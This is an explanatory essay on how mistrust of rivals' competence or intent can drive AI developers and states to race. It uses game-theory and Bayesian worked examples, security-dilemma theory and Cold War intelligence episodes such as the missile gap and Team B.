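# Mistrust of rivals' safety practices as a cause of AI racing

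## How mistrust can drive a race even when safety is cheap

An AI race is a competition between AI developers in which each side accepts more risk, or moves faster, than it would alone, so as not to finish second. The sides may be companies or states, above all the United States and China. They hurry partly for the rewards of being first, and perhaps partly because they mistrust each other. *Mistrust of competence* is the belief that a rival will fail to make its AI safe, through carelessness, haste or lack of skill. *Mistrust of intent* is the belief that a rival would use a working system to dominate others. A developer that holds either belief may decide that it should finish first, even if that means taking less care. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see this as a danger for otherwise responsible developers, who might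 cut corners for fear that a competitor will gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all rivals.

### The hope that cheap safety would be enough

*Safety cost* is the time, money or capability a developer gives up to make a system safe. Writers on AI safety usually call it the alignment tax, where "alignment" means getting an AI system to do what its designers intend. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and credits Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, with popularizing the term.

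If developers are tempted to skip safety because it is a burden, making the burden small enough should remove the temptation, even for reckless developers, who also want systems that work. *Alignment Tax*, by markovial, on the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, describes the best case, in which aligning a system does not reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one.

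*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates losses of performance, development expenses and delays before release, and offers some early figures from OpenAI. By the post's own rough guess, developing InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model trained to follow instructions, cost between 5 and 20% of what GPT-3 had cost, and the delay for such training later fell from about nine months to three. The post warns that in a competitive market even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive, because customers can switch. It also reports that the performance tax can be negative, since customers mostly preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size. *The case for a negative alignment tax* considers whether alignment taxes could be negative more generally. *against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) argues that developers could bear a small positive tax anyway, because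 the market for very capable AI would probably consist of a few rather conservative technology giants and be far from efficient.

These arguments concern the size of the cost more than what a developer thinks its competitor is doing. A developer could find its own safety work quite affordable and still hurry because it expects a competitor to neglect safety. Its beliefs about the competitor may not reflect the real cost of safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats the two separately. It names five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety. Four concern gains and losses, such as how much a company loses if it is careful and the others are not. The fifth is trust between developers.

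### A worked example

An example with made-up numbers shows how trust can matter on its own. Developers A and B are competing to build a very powerful system. A values its own safe win at 1, a safe win by B at *v*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three outcomes in a model of two states. If A takes its time, its system will be safe with probability *a*. A believes that B's system will be safe with probability *q*.

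At first each has an even chance of winning. Hurrying lifts A's chance from 0.5 to 0.7 and adds a risk *h* that A's own system fails. A therefore compares two sums:

- taking its time: 0.5*a* + 0.5*qv*
- hurrying: 0.7(*a* − *h*) + 0.3*qv*

The second is larger when *h* is below (2/7)(*a* − *qv*). The term *a* − *qv* is the difference between what A expects from winning and from losing, before any hurry. If A expects the same from both, it has no reason to take extra risk to win.

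| Situation | *a* | *q* | *v* | Most added risk A accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trusts B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | none |
| A doubts B's competence | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1 | 12.9 points |
| A doubts B's intent | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 13.6 points |
| A doubts both | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 20.0 points |
| Safety becomes cheaper for A, which still doubts B's competence | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1 | 14.0 points |
| Safety becomes cheaper for both, and A knows it | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | none |
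| Safety becomes cheaper for both, but A doubts B's intent | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 14.1 points |

The two kinds of mistrust act through the same product, *qv*. A developer that thinks its rival careless will accept about 13 percentage points of extra danger, and one that thinks its rival power-hungry will accept about 14, so an observer who sees only that the developer is hurrying cannot tell which doubt is the cause. Together the two doubts justify 20 points rather than 27, because B's intentions matter only if B's system works.

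However, *v* does not distinguish mistrust from self-interest. A may set it at 0.5 because it fears what B would do with a powerful system, or because it wants the profits or prestige for itself and does not suspect B at all. The arithmetic is the same either way, so a company that hurries for money can truthfully say that a rival's victory would be much worse than its own. Other evidence is needed to tell whether mistrust is causing the company to race or is only its excuse.

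If A would rather risk catastrophe than lose, *v* can even fall below zero. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In that case, confidence in B's competence makes A more reckless, because A dreads a safe victory for B.

### Two games

Game theorists have two standard models of how two sides can end up racing when both would have preferred mutual restraint. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this with payoffs of 3 each if both hold back, 2 each if both race, and 4 for a lone racer and 0 for the other side if only one races. In a *trust dilemma*, also called an assurance game or stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races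 only if it expects the other to race. The paper's payoffs for this game are 5 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, and 3 for a lone racer and 0 for the other side if only one races.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) distinguishes the prisoner's dilemma from the trust dilemma by their equilibria, pairs of choices that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both sides race. The trust dilemma has two, mutual racing and mutual restraint, and which one results depends on what each side expects the other to do. Which game describes the real contest is disputed.

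In the worked example, A's estimate of B's care also helps determine which game A is playing, even when the technology stays the same. Suppose that hurrying adds 5 points of risk to either system, that the odds return to even if both hurry, and that *a* is 0.95 and *v* is 1. If A puts *q* above 0.875, it does not hurry, whatever B does. Between 0.775 and 0.875, it hurries only if it expects B to hurry, as in a trust dilemma. Below 0.775, it hurries whatever B does, and if B reasons likewise, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma.

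### What cheaper safety changes

If safety becomes cheaper for A alone, A can afford more of it. Suppose *a* rises from 0.95 to 0.99 while *q* stays at 0.5. The extra risk A will accept then rises from about 13 points to about 14, because A's own victory has become a better prospect and B's has not. This is a mild form of risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk once an activity has become safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of technology races between states, finds that under some conditions such behaviour can weaken or even reverse the benefit of making a technology safer. In this example it only weakens the benefit. When A takes the most risk it will tolerate, the probability that its hurried system is safe rises from 0.82 to 0.85, so about three of the four points of improvement remain.

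The hope is also right about the size of the reward for hurrying, which the example has so far held fixed. Raising the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7 is a large reward. If safety work takes so little time that skipping it would raise A's chance only to 0.52, the fraction 2/7 shrinks to 1/26. With *q* at 0.5, A will then accept less than 2 percentage points of added risk. If skipping safety work would not raise A's chance at all, mistrust gives A no reason to skip it.

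But even a developer that runs every cheap test can hurry by moving on to a more capable system before anyone properly understands the last one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing harms safety research partly by leaving less time for it at each level of capability and drawing labour away from it. On that view, the pace can be dangerous even if safety work on today's system costs little, and mistrust can do more to drive a race than the alignment tax alone would suggest.

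### The main objection

If everyone knows that safety requires little sacrifice, A should expect B to take precautions too, so *q* should rise with *a*. If both are 0.99 and *v* is 1, A again accepts no added risk. The hope is fulfilled in this case, because A's mistrust of B's competence came from the sacrifice that safety required and disappears with it.

This seems correct, though incomplete, and it narrows the claim. Mistrust is an independent cause of racing only where beliefs don't match the facts. If B really is careless and A knows it, B's carelessness is the cause, and A's mistrust transmits its effect. Cheaper safety also does not by itself reduce mistrust of B's intent. With *a* and *q* both at 0.99 and *v* at 0.5, A still accepts about 14 points. For this kind of mistrust, the relevant facts are B's plans, and A's fear is an independent cause only to the extent that A misjudges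 them.

A developer can easily misjudge a rival's safety practices, mainly because outsiders cannot see how the rival works. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) include among their motivating questions whether an AI developer can verify that its competitors follow good practice rather than cut corners. They argue that published ethics principles are not enough, because outsiders are often badly placed to check an organisation's conduct against them, which feeds accusations of "ethics washing". They expect better verification to reduce the pressure to cut corners, though they concede that some important claims cannot be verified. Verification could also reveal that the rival is as careless as A feared. Racing makes verification harder because, as Rendall and colleagues note, it encourages secrecy. So even if safety became cheap, A might still be unable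 to see what precautions B takes.

In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's earlier moves. This gives some support to the idea that behaviour depends on the rival as well as on willingness to take risks. However, the experiment was a simplified game in which participants responded to past moves, whereas a real developer often has to guess what its rival is doing.

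Full knowledge of rivals' safety practices would still not guarantee agreement, because standards of risk differ. Rendall and colleagues observe that even those who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. B may spend heavily on tests that A considers inadequate, and A will then keep *q* low despite knowing B's budget. Having more developers makes the problem worse. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the least cautious may determine the outcome for all, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Some low estimates of *q* are also reasonable. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects in 37 countries aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across cognitive tasks, and several of these projects belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns.

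Doubts about motives are even harder to correct, since an audit of safety tests cannot show what a company or government will do with a system that passes them. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit in order to study a bad case, but they do not believe this and warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that a country that races may convince its opponent that racing is necessary, or that mutual restraint was never possible, and so bring about the race it expected. The opponent's haste then looks like confirmation, so a belief that was false at first can start a spiral of fear.

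## The security dilemma and the worst-case reading of rivals, 1950 to 2005

The political scientist John Herz described this kind of spiral early in the Cold War and named the underlying problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). In his account, when groups live side by side with no higher authority over them, each fears attack or domination and gathers power to protect itself. Its neighbours then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Since none of them can ever feel entirely safe, the competition goes on even if nobody wants conquest.

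The British historian Herbert Butterfield made a similar argument in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950). He argued that people at war see good men fighting bad ones, and that historians only later notice the predicament that trapped both sides. Each side feels its own fear keenly and knows that it means no harm, so it cannot understand why the other is nervous.

The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its standard form in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A *security dilemma* exists when much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states have few such harmless precautions. Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut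 off their trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British concluded that it could only be meant for attack. Jervis agrees that the fleet was meant for use against Britain, but argues that the British overlooked how vulnerable German trade and colonies already were to British power.

In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser stresses that the security dilemma can draw states with compatible goals into a spiral of competition, or even war, while all of them act rationally.

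Herz's theory of the security dilemma fits rival states better than rival companies. A government could impose the same safety rules on two AI companies in its country, so the dilemma applies to them only where the law does not reach.

### When the dilemma is mild and when it is severe

Jervis argued that the strength of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. If a state must spend more than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces, arms races are likely. If striking first also brings a large benefit, any crisis may turn into a war.

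The other variable is whether observers can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. A line of forts with fixed guns cannot occupy a neighbour's land. Most weapons are harder to classify, and Jervis quotes the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who thought the answer depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Together the two variables produce four situations:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
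|---|---|---|
| Offence and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous. States that want only safety buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | A milder security dilemma. States can often make themselves safe without greatly endangering others. |
| Offence and defence look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. An aggressor's preparations give warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming anyone. |

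Jervis thought that the milder dilemma came closest to most periods of history, and that Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous case. His account suggests that leaders' beliefs about a technology can matter as much as its capabilities. Europe's leaders expected attackers to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had understood the available technology, they could have been in the doubly stable case.

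If the same training run serves commerce, defence and domination, AI development belongs in the top row of the table. Jervis observes that a rival's new transport links alarmed governments more when the links had no commercial value, because only military plans could explain them. A large training run nearly always has a commercial explanation, so it doesn't show whether the developer has hostile plans.

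Which column applies depends on how much a lead is worth. If the first developer of superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would gain a decisive advantage, the case is doubly dangerous. Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that if capabilities improved gradually, other states could keep rough parity by running their own projects. The milder dilemma would then describe the situation better.

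They also dispute the row, arguing that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, which would make an agreement easier to verify. This is plausible for a dedicated government programme, but less so if superintelligence arrives as the next version of a model that a company already sells to the public, since the preparations would then look like ordinary business.

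A state's vulnerability also affects how soon it must react to a possible threat. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could safely wait until an adversary had made its intentions clear, because the sea protected it. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would have been in grave danger by then, so it had to react to much weaker signs of trouble. A developer that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage is in Austria's position. It also loses one of the remedies that Jervis recommends, which is to break a large bargain into a series of small exchanges so that no single betrayal does much harm. That remedy works only if both sides can survive a betrayal and respond to it.

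### Reading the worst into a rival

The argument so far depends only on uncertainty. People often go further and engage in *worst-case attribution*, which means explaining a rival's ambiguous behaviour by the most hostile or reckless motive that fits it. They attribute the rival's conduct to its character but their own to circumstances, and they assume the rival knows that they pose no threat.

The psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed in 1971 that people generally explain their own actions by the situation and other people's by character. When Bertram Malle reviewed 173 studies in 2006, he found almost no such difference on average. He did find one for negative events, which would include a rival's apparent recklessness.

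Jervis gives more attention to the belief that the rival knows one's good intentions. If A thinks B knows that A's arms are defensive, A will see no legitimate reason for B to object to them and will take any objection as proof of aggression. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, reasoned this way before a Senate committee about the treaty that founded NATO. Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning an attack had cause to fear the treaty. Acheson agreed, and added that anyone who complained should remember the Biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. By this reasoning, an innocent Soviet Union could not have felt threatened. An AI developer that assumes its good intentions are obvious can make the same mistake. It will see a competitor's haste as greed or recklessness, and overlook the possibility that the competitor is responding to the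 developer's own latest release.

Assuming the worst about a rival can also narrow the choices that planners consider. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, and recommended building. It left out the possibility that neither side would build.

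Once decision-makers hold such a view, more information may not change it. Jervis (1968) argues in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that they tend to fit new evidence into their existing beliefs, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and they are confident. He cites an experiment in which people took longer to recognise playing cards whose suits and colours did not match, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards.

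But Jervis argues that this is not simply irrational, because nobody can interpret facts without some theory, and a government with good grounds for thinking a rival aggressive is right to be suspicious of its gestures. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler, but he did not weigh each Nazi action with an open mind either. Jervis suggests that people who turn out to be right are often no more open to new evidence than those who turn out to be wrong.

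### What fear does to the evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a single oversight can matter. The numbers that follow are only an illustration. Developer A puts the probability that B is hostile at 0.3, and thinks that a hostile B would race with probability 0.95. If B is harmless, it may still race out of fear of A, and A puts the probability of that at 0.7. A then sees B race. To find the new probability that B is hostile, A divides the chance of a hostile B racing by the chance of any B racing:

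- hostile and racing: 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285
- harmless and racing: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49
- new estimate: 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.49) ≈ 0.37

The estimate rises only slightly, because a frightened B would probably have done the same thing. If A overlooks B's fear and thinks a harmless B would race with a probability of only 0.1, the second line falls to 0.07 and the new estimate is 0.285 / 0.355, or about 0.80. A has seen the same behaviour and its arithmetic is correct, so the higher estimate comes entirely from its mistake about how a harmless rival would behave.

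The error also affects how much danger A will accept. In the earlier example, A could raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7 by hurrying. Suppose that both systems would be safe with probability 0.95 if A took its time. Suppose also that A considers a victory by a hostile B as bad as a disaster, and a safe victory by a harmless B as good as its own. If A puts the probability that B is hostile at 0.37, it will accept up to 10 percentage points of added risk that its own system is unsafe, compared with nearly 22 points if it puts that probability at 0.80.

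A's haste then gives a harmless B more reason to race. As B grows more frightened, A should treat B's racing as weaker evidence of hostility. If a harmless B were as likely to race as a hostile one, A would learn nothing from seeing it race, and A's estimate should stay at 0.3. But if A keeps using the mistaken figure of 0.1 and treats B's next acceleration as fresh evidence, its estimate rises from 0.80 to about 0.97, because it is counting its own effect on B as evidence of B's character.

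### When the rival really is hostile

Mistaken beliefs can also lead to war without a spiral. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted the *spiral model* with the thinking behind deterrence, which later writers call the *deterrence model*. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that in both models, states adopt policies that cause war because they wrongly expect the other side to comply. In the spiral model, states exaggerate each other's hostility, and threats meant to restrain a frightened rival make it more dangerous. In the deterrence model, according to Domsalla's summary in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, the danger is that an aggressor will think the defenders of the existing order lack capability or resolve. Reassurance is therefore the right response to a spiral but not to an aggressor.

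In 1951 a reviewer in The Spectator's *Reviews of the Week* thought that Butterfield carried Christian charity almost to excess, because the power of bad men is never negligible. British policy in the 1930s is the usual example of the danger of reading a rival too charitably. British leaders were inclined to believe that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about how the First World War had begun. Jervis writes that their policy was well designed to avoid needless conflict with a Germany content with its place, but that it "helped destroy Europe".

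The Bayesian example can represent this mistake too. Suppose that a harmless B would race with probability only 0.1, perhaps because it feels quite secure. A has learned to look for frightened rivals everywhere, so it uses 0.7 instead and arrives at 0.37 when it should have arrived at 0.80. The example shows that A needs to find out how frightened B is, which depends partly on A's own conduct. It gives no general reason to be trusting.

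A cannot learn from either model which situation it is in. Jervis complained in 1968 that writers who explained the Cold War as a spiral mostly assumed that the Soviet Union was defensive and offered little evidence for it. He thought the two camps' disagreement came from their different views of Soviet intentions and had little to do with their general theories of international politics. According to *To understand international politics, you need to "think about thinking"* (Poast 2021), Jervis held that both models are necessary to explain the world wars.

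A conflict can reinforce itself without any misreading. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* includes cases in which a state takes security measures knowing that they threaten others. An AI developer might likewise know that its progress frightens a competitor and go ahead anyway. Better information about the competitor's fear would then not change its behaviour.

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd examined what observers should conclude from conflict. He calls a state trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Mistrust can bring trustworthy states into conflict, but untrustworthy states enter conflict more readily, so conflict should make an observer somewhat more suspicious of the states involved. The modest rise from 0.3 to 0.37 reflects the same reasoning. Kydd concluded that most of the growth in mistrust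 early in the Cold War was justified, because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. If he is right, accurate suspicion did much to cause even the best-known supposed spiral.

Offensive realists go further, arguing that the lack of any authority above states pushes them to seek as much power as they can. John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that a state can never be certain of another's intentions, and that benign intentions can change quickly. He concluded that the safest course is to become stronger than everyone else. Jervis agrees in part, because leaders cannot bind their successors and even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that a peaceful state will remain peaceful.

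Two states can both be uncertain about a rival's intentions, but if one puts the chance of hostility at 5% and the other at 80%, they will usually have good reason to act differently. The offensive realists' conclusion is strongest when a single mistake would be fatal, because even 5% may then seem too high. The belief in a decisive AI advantage matters so much partly for this reason, since it can make a developer act on suspicions it would otherwise have set aside.

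### Costly signals

Words alone seldom settle such doubts, because a hostile state would claim to be peaceful as readily as a peaceful one would. Kydd's answer is the *costly signal*, an act whose drawbacks a trustworthy state would accept and an untrustworthy one would not. Drawbacks that both would accept do not help to tell them apart.

Suppose A has come to put the probability that B is hostile at an inflated 0.80, and B then agrees to limit its project. If A believes that a harmless B would agree with probability 0.6 and a hostile B with probability 0.05, its estimate should fall to about 0.25. If A instead believes that a hostile B would agree with probability 0.5, perhaps because B could easily evade the limit, the estimate should fall only to about 0.77. B's agreement can therefore correct most of A's earlier misreading or almost none of it, depending on what A thinks a hostile rival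 would give up.

This makes the size of a signal hard to get right. A hostile state can make a small concession to lull others while giving up little. A large concession is more convincing but leaves a peaceful state exposed if its rival is hostile. Kydd was fairly optimistic that states could find something in between. In *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) he had already argued that states seeking only security can usually make this known, for instance through open democratic debate, and therefore rarely fight each other. A government or company that works in secret is less able to reassure rivals this way.

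Jervis's distinction between offence and defence helps to show which acts would convince rivals that a state is peaceful. Building fortifications proves little, because aggressors also want protection while they attack elsewhere. Hitler, for example, built a line of forts. Going without weapons that an attacker would need is better evidence, but only where observers can tell those weapons from defensive ones, which is difficult with AI.

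Safety testing has the same weakness as the forts, since a developer that wanted to dominate others would also want its system to work and to obey it. A verifiable limit on the scale of training would signal intent more convincingly, because it would deprive a hostile developer of the capability it wanted. But it would be riskier for a harmless developer to offer first, because a rival that did not accept the same limit might gain the lead that the developer feared.

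## Weapons programmes driven by beliefs about a rival, 1939 to 1992

A state that mistrusts its rival usually has to act before it can learn whether it was right. Historians can sometimes find out later from captured laboratories, declassified estimates and defectors, as they have for four episodes between 1939 and 1992. These episodes help distinguish the role of fear in starting weapons programmes from the role of other interests in continuing them. They cannot establish how often fear of a rival is mistaken, because false alarms attract more study than accurate estimates do.

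### The German atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, began largely out of fear that Germany would build one first. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in 1938, and Germany still had leading physicists such as Werner Heisenberg. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, many people thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead. The Germans were also collecting heavy water, and no one could think of any use for it except starting a chain reaction in uranium, according to an article in The New York Review of Books.

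According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, fear of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942, as the Americans were moving from research to production. That June the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had seen no intelligence about the German project. He assumed, correctly, that German scientists understood the possibilities as well as he did. But at about the same time Germany decided against an all-out effort, because it judged the task too large and thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. Wellerstein considers Compton's fear genuine but self-serving, since Compton wanted the American programme to go faster.

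The German physicists made the opposite mistake and underestimated their rival. Restricted Data's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) quotes conversations among ten of them in British captivity when they heard about Hiroshima. Heisenberg suggested that some American dilettante was bluffing. Scientists on both sides knew much the same physics, and the side that expected competition built the bomb. This fits the idea that beliefs about a rival can drive a programme, although Germany was also much less able to afford one.

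The Americans learned gradually that the German bomb project was going nowhere. British intelligence had concluded this by the end of 1943, because it could easily account for Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would require. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not accept this conclusion as final while there were definite possibilities that it was wrong. His standard was almost impossible to meet, because failing to find a bomb project does not prove that there is none.

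Better evidence came from the Alsos mission, a group of scientists and officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe to seize papers, equipment and people. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, examined documents and laboratories, interviewed scientists and had river water checked for radioactivity. In November 1944 he concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one within a reasonable time. Groves apparently was not convinced until the spring of 1945.

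The work continued anyway. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with Germany. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Los Alamos laboratory, and he later said that his purpose in being there had disappeared. By then the project had acquired another purpose, to provide a weapon against Japan. President Roosevelt's science adviser, Vannevar Bush, had raised that possibility with him in June 1943. Fear of Germany therefore explains the acceleration of 1942 much better than it explains the completion of the bomb in 1945. Institutional momentum may also have helped keep the project going.

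### The bomber and missile gaps

In the mid-1950s American officials believed the Soviet Union was building a large fleet of long-range bombers, and they forecast several times as many as it ever deployed. American U-2 spy planes began flying over Soviet territory in 1956, and their photographs showed far too few bombers to support the forecasts.

By then the worry was shifting to intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), against which there was no defence. The Soviet Union successfully tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. The Americans did not know how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build, and they misjudged the number. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study by Bird and Bird for the CIA, attributes the error to Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence, biased analysis, deceptive Soviet announcements and the success of the tests.

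A CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), recorded what American agencies had forecast in 1960:

| Agency | Soviet ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs on launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

Institutional interest and honest uncertainty probably both contributed to the differences between forecasts of Soviet missile numbers. The Air Force, which stood to operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest forecasts. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. However, the CIA had no missiles to buy, and its figure for 1961 was much closer to the Air Force's.

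In September 1961 a *National Intelligence Estimate* put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers. Later accounts usually put the number of operational missiles outside the test range at about four. Photographs from Corona, the first American spy satellite, did much to correct the earlier overestimate, and an internal CIA history (1975) also credits agents and communications intelligence. Bird and Bird conclude that a missile gap did exist but favoured the United States.

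The false alarm had already helped to start or speed up about a dozen American programmes for strategic attack. Bird and Bird write that the new estimate gave the government a basis for rationalizing its purchases in 1962 and 1963. In March 1963, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* reported no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match American numbers, but expressed doubt that it would accept strategic inferiority. The American ICBM force still kept growing until 1967, when it levelled off at 1,054 missiles.

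Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence for nearly all of that period, said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. His explanation is partly convincing, because satellites could show the missiles that existed in 1961 but not those the Soviet Union might build by 1967. It also favours McNamara, who had approved the purchases. The Air Force had wanted far more missiles than it got, and by 1961 the programmes had contractors and supporters in Congress. The original mistake helped to create these interests, which then sustained the build-up independently of it.

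The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by pretending that his country was ahead. A state that exaggerates its strength may gain prestige or deter an attack, but it also gives its rival a reason to build more. The Soviet force eventually grew. Another estimate in the State Department's published records put it at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, so the Army and Navy's forecast for 1963 was roughly a year early. This growth is consistent with the spiral model, but the number of launchers isn't enough to establish why the Soviet government built them.

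### Team B

After the missile gap, American forecasters made the opposite mistake and for several years underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would deploy. Critics accused the intelligence agencies of complacency. In 1976 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, got the government to try an experiment in which a group of outsiders, who became known as Team B, examined the evidence alongside the government's own analysts. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the group that studied Soviet objectives. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz and General Daniel Graham among those present.

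Nobody seems to have ordered Team B's members to assume the worst about the Soviet Union, and such an order would hardly have been necessary. A critic quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* objects to the choice of members, all of whom, he writes, had made careers of viewing the Soviet threat with alarm.

Team B's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), shows how worst-case attribution can turn a lack of evidence into a reason for concern. The team knew of no Soviet system in service that could detect submarines by means other than sound. It found this hard to understand, given the effort it thought the Soviet Union had put into the problem, and suggested that such systems might already be in operation. Team B thus treated missing evidence as a possible sign of Soviet success, which went further than Groves's refusal to treat it as proof that Germany had no bomb.

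According to *Team B*, an encyclopedia article, the group expected the Soviet Union to have produced perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. The article also quotes Raymond Garthoff, a scholar of Soviet policy, who reviewed the declassified records and judged that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong.

Defenders of the exercise put more weight on its account of how the agencies worked. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of Team B's report, with an introduction that praises its criticism of rivalry between agencies and of their habit of studying each Soviet weapons programme in isolation. An internal review, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, had already agreed that the agencies made too little effort to understand the motives behind Soviet policy, but it found Team B's report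 poorly documented and its charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic". Team B could be right about a weakness in the agencies' methods even though it got the numbers badly wrong.

Correcting the estimates again did little to reverse the build-up. In 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since 1976, yet American military spending continued to rise until the middle of the decade. Team B's influence does not fully explain this, because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 had persuaded many Americans that the Soviet Union was aggressive, regardless of how many bombers it had.

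### Soviet biological weapons

Team B's dark view of Soviet intentions also had more support than its critics could know, because the Soviet Union was secretly violating a major arms treaty. President Nixon had ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which banned such weapons but did not provide for on-site inspection. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971. The Soviet programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production.

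Many people inside the Soviet programme believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, formerly second-in-command of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian agency that did much of the work, recalls in *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe "a word" of Nixon's announcement. They noticed that some American weapons scientists had moved to a new army unit for biological defence at the same site. Zilinskas (2016) reports in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed had attended KGB briefings on the supposed American programme, and that some had found the briefings crude.

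The American government had encouraged the belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent told the Soviets that the offensive programme was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

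It is uncertain how much the American deception affected the Soviet programme. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought the false stories might have led to the great expansion of Soviet anthrax production. In 2014 Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the stories had not affected the decision to violate the convention. The two claims are compatible, since a government that had already decided to violate the convention might still have made more anthrax because of a false report. The Central Committee papers that Leitenberg obtained never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992 and provide little evidence of what leaders believed in 1971. The records of the decision remain classified.

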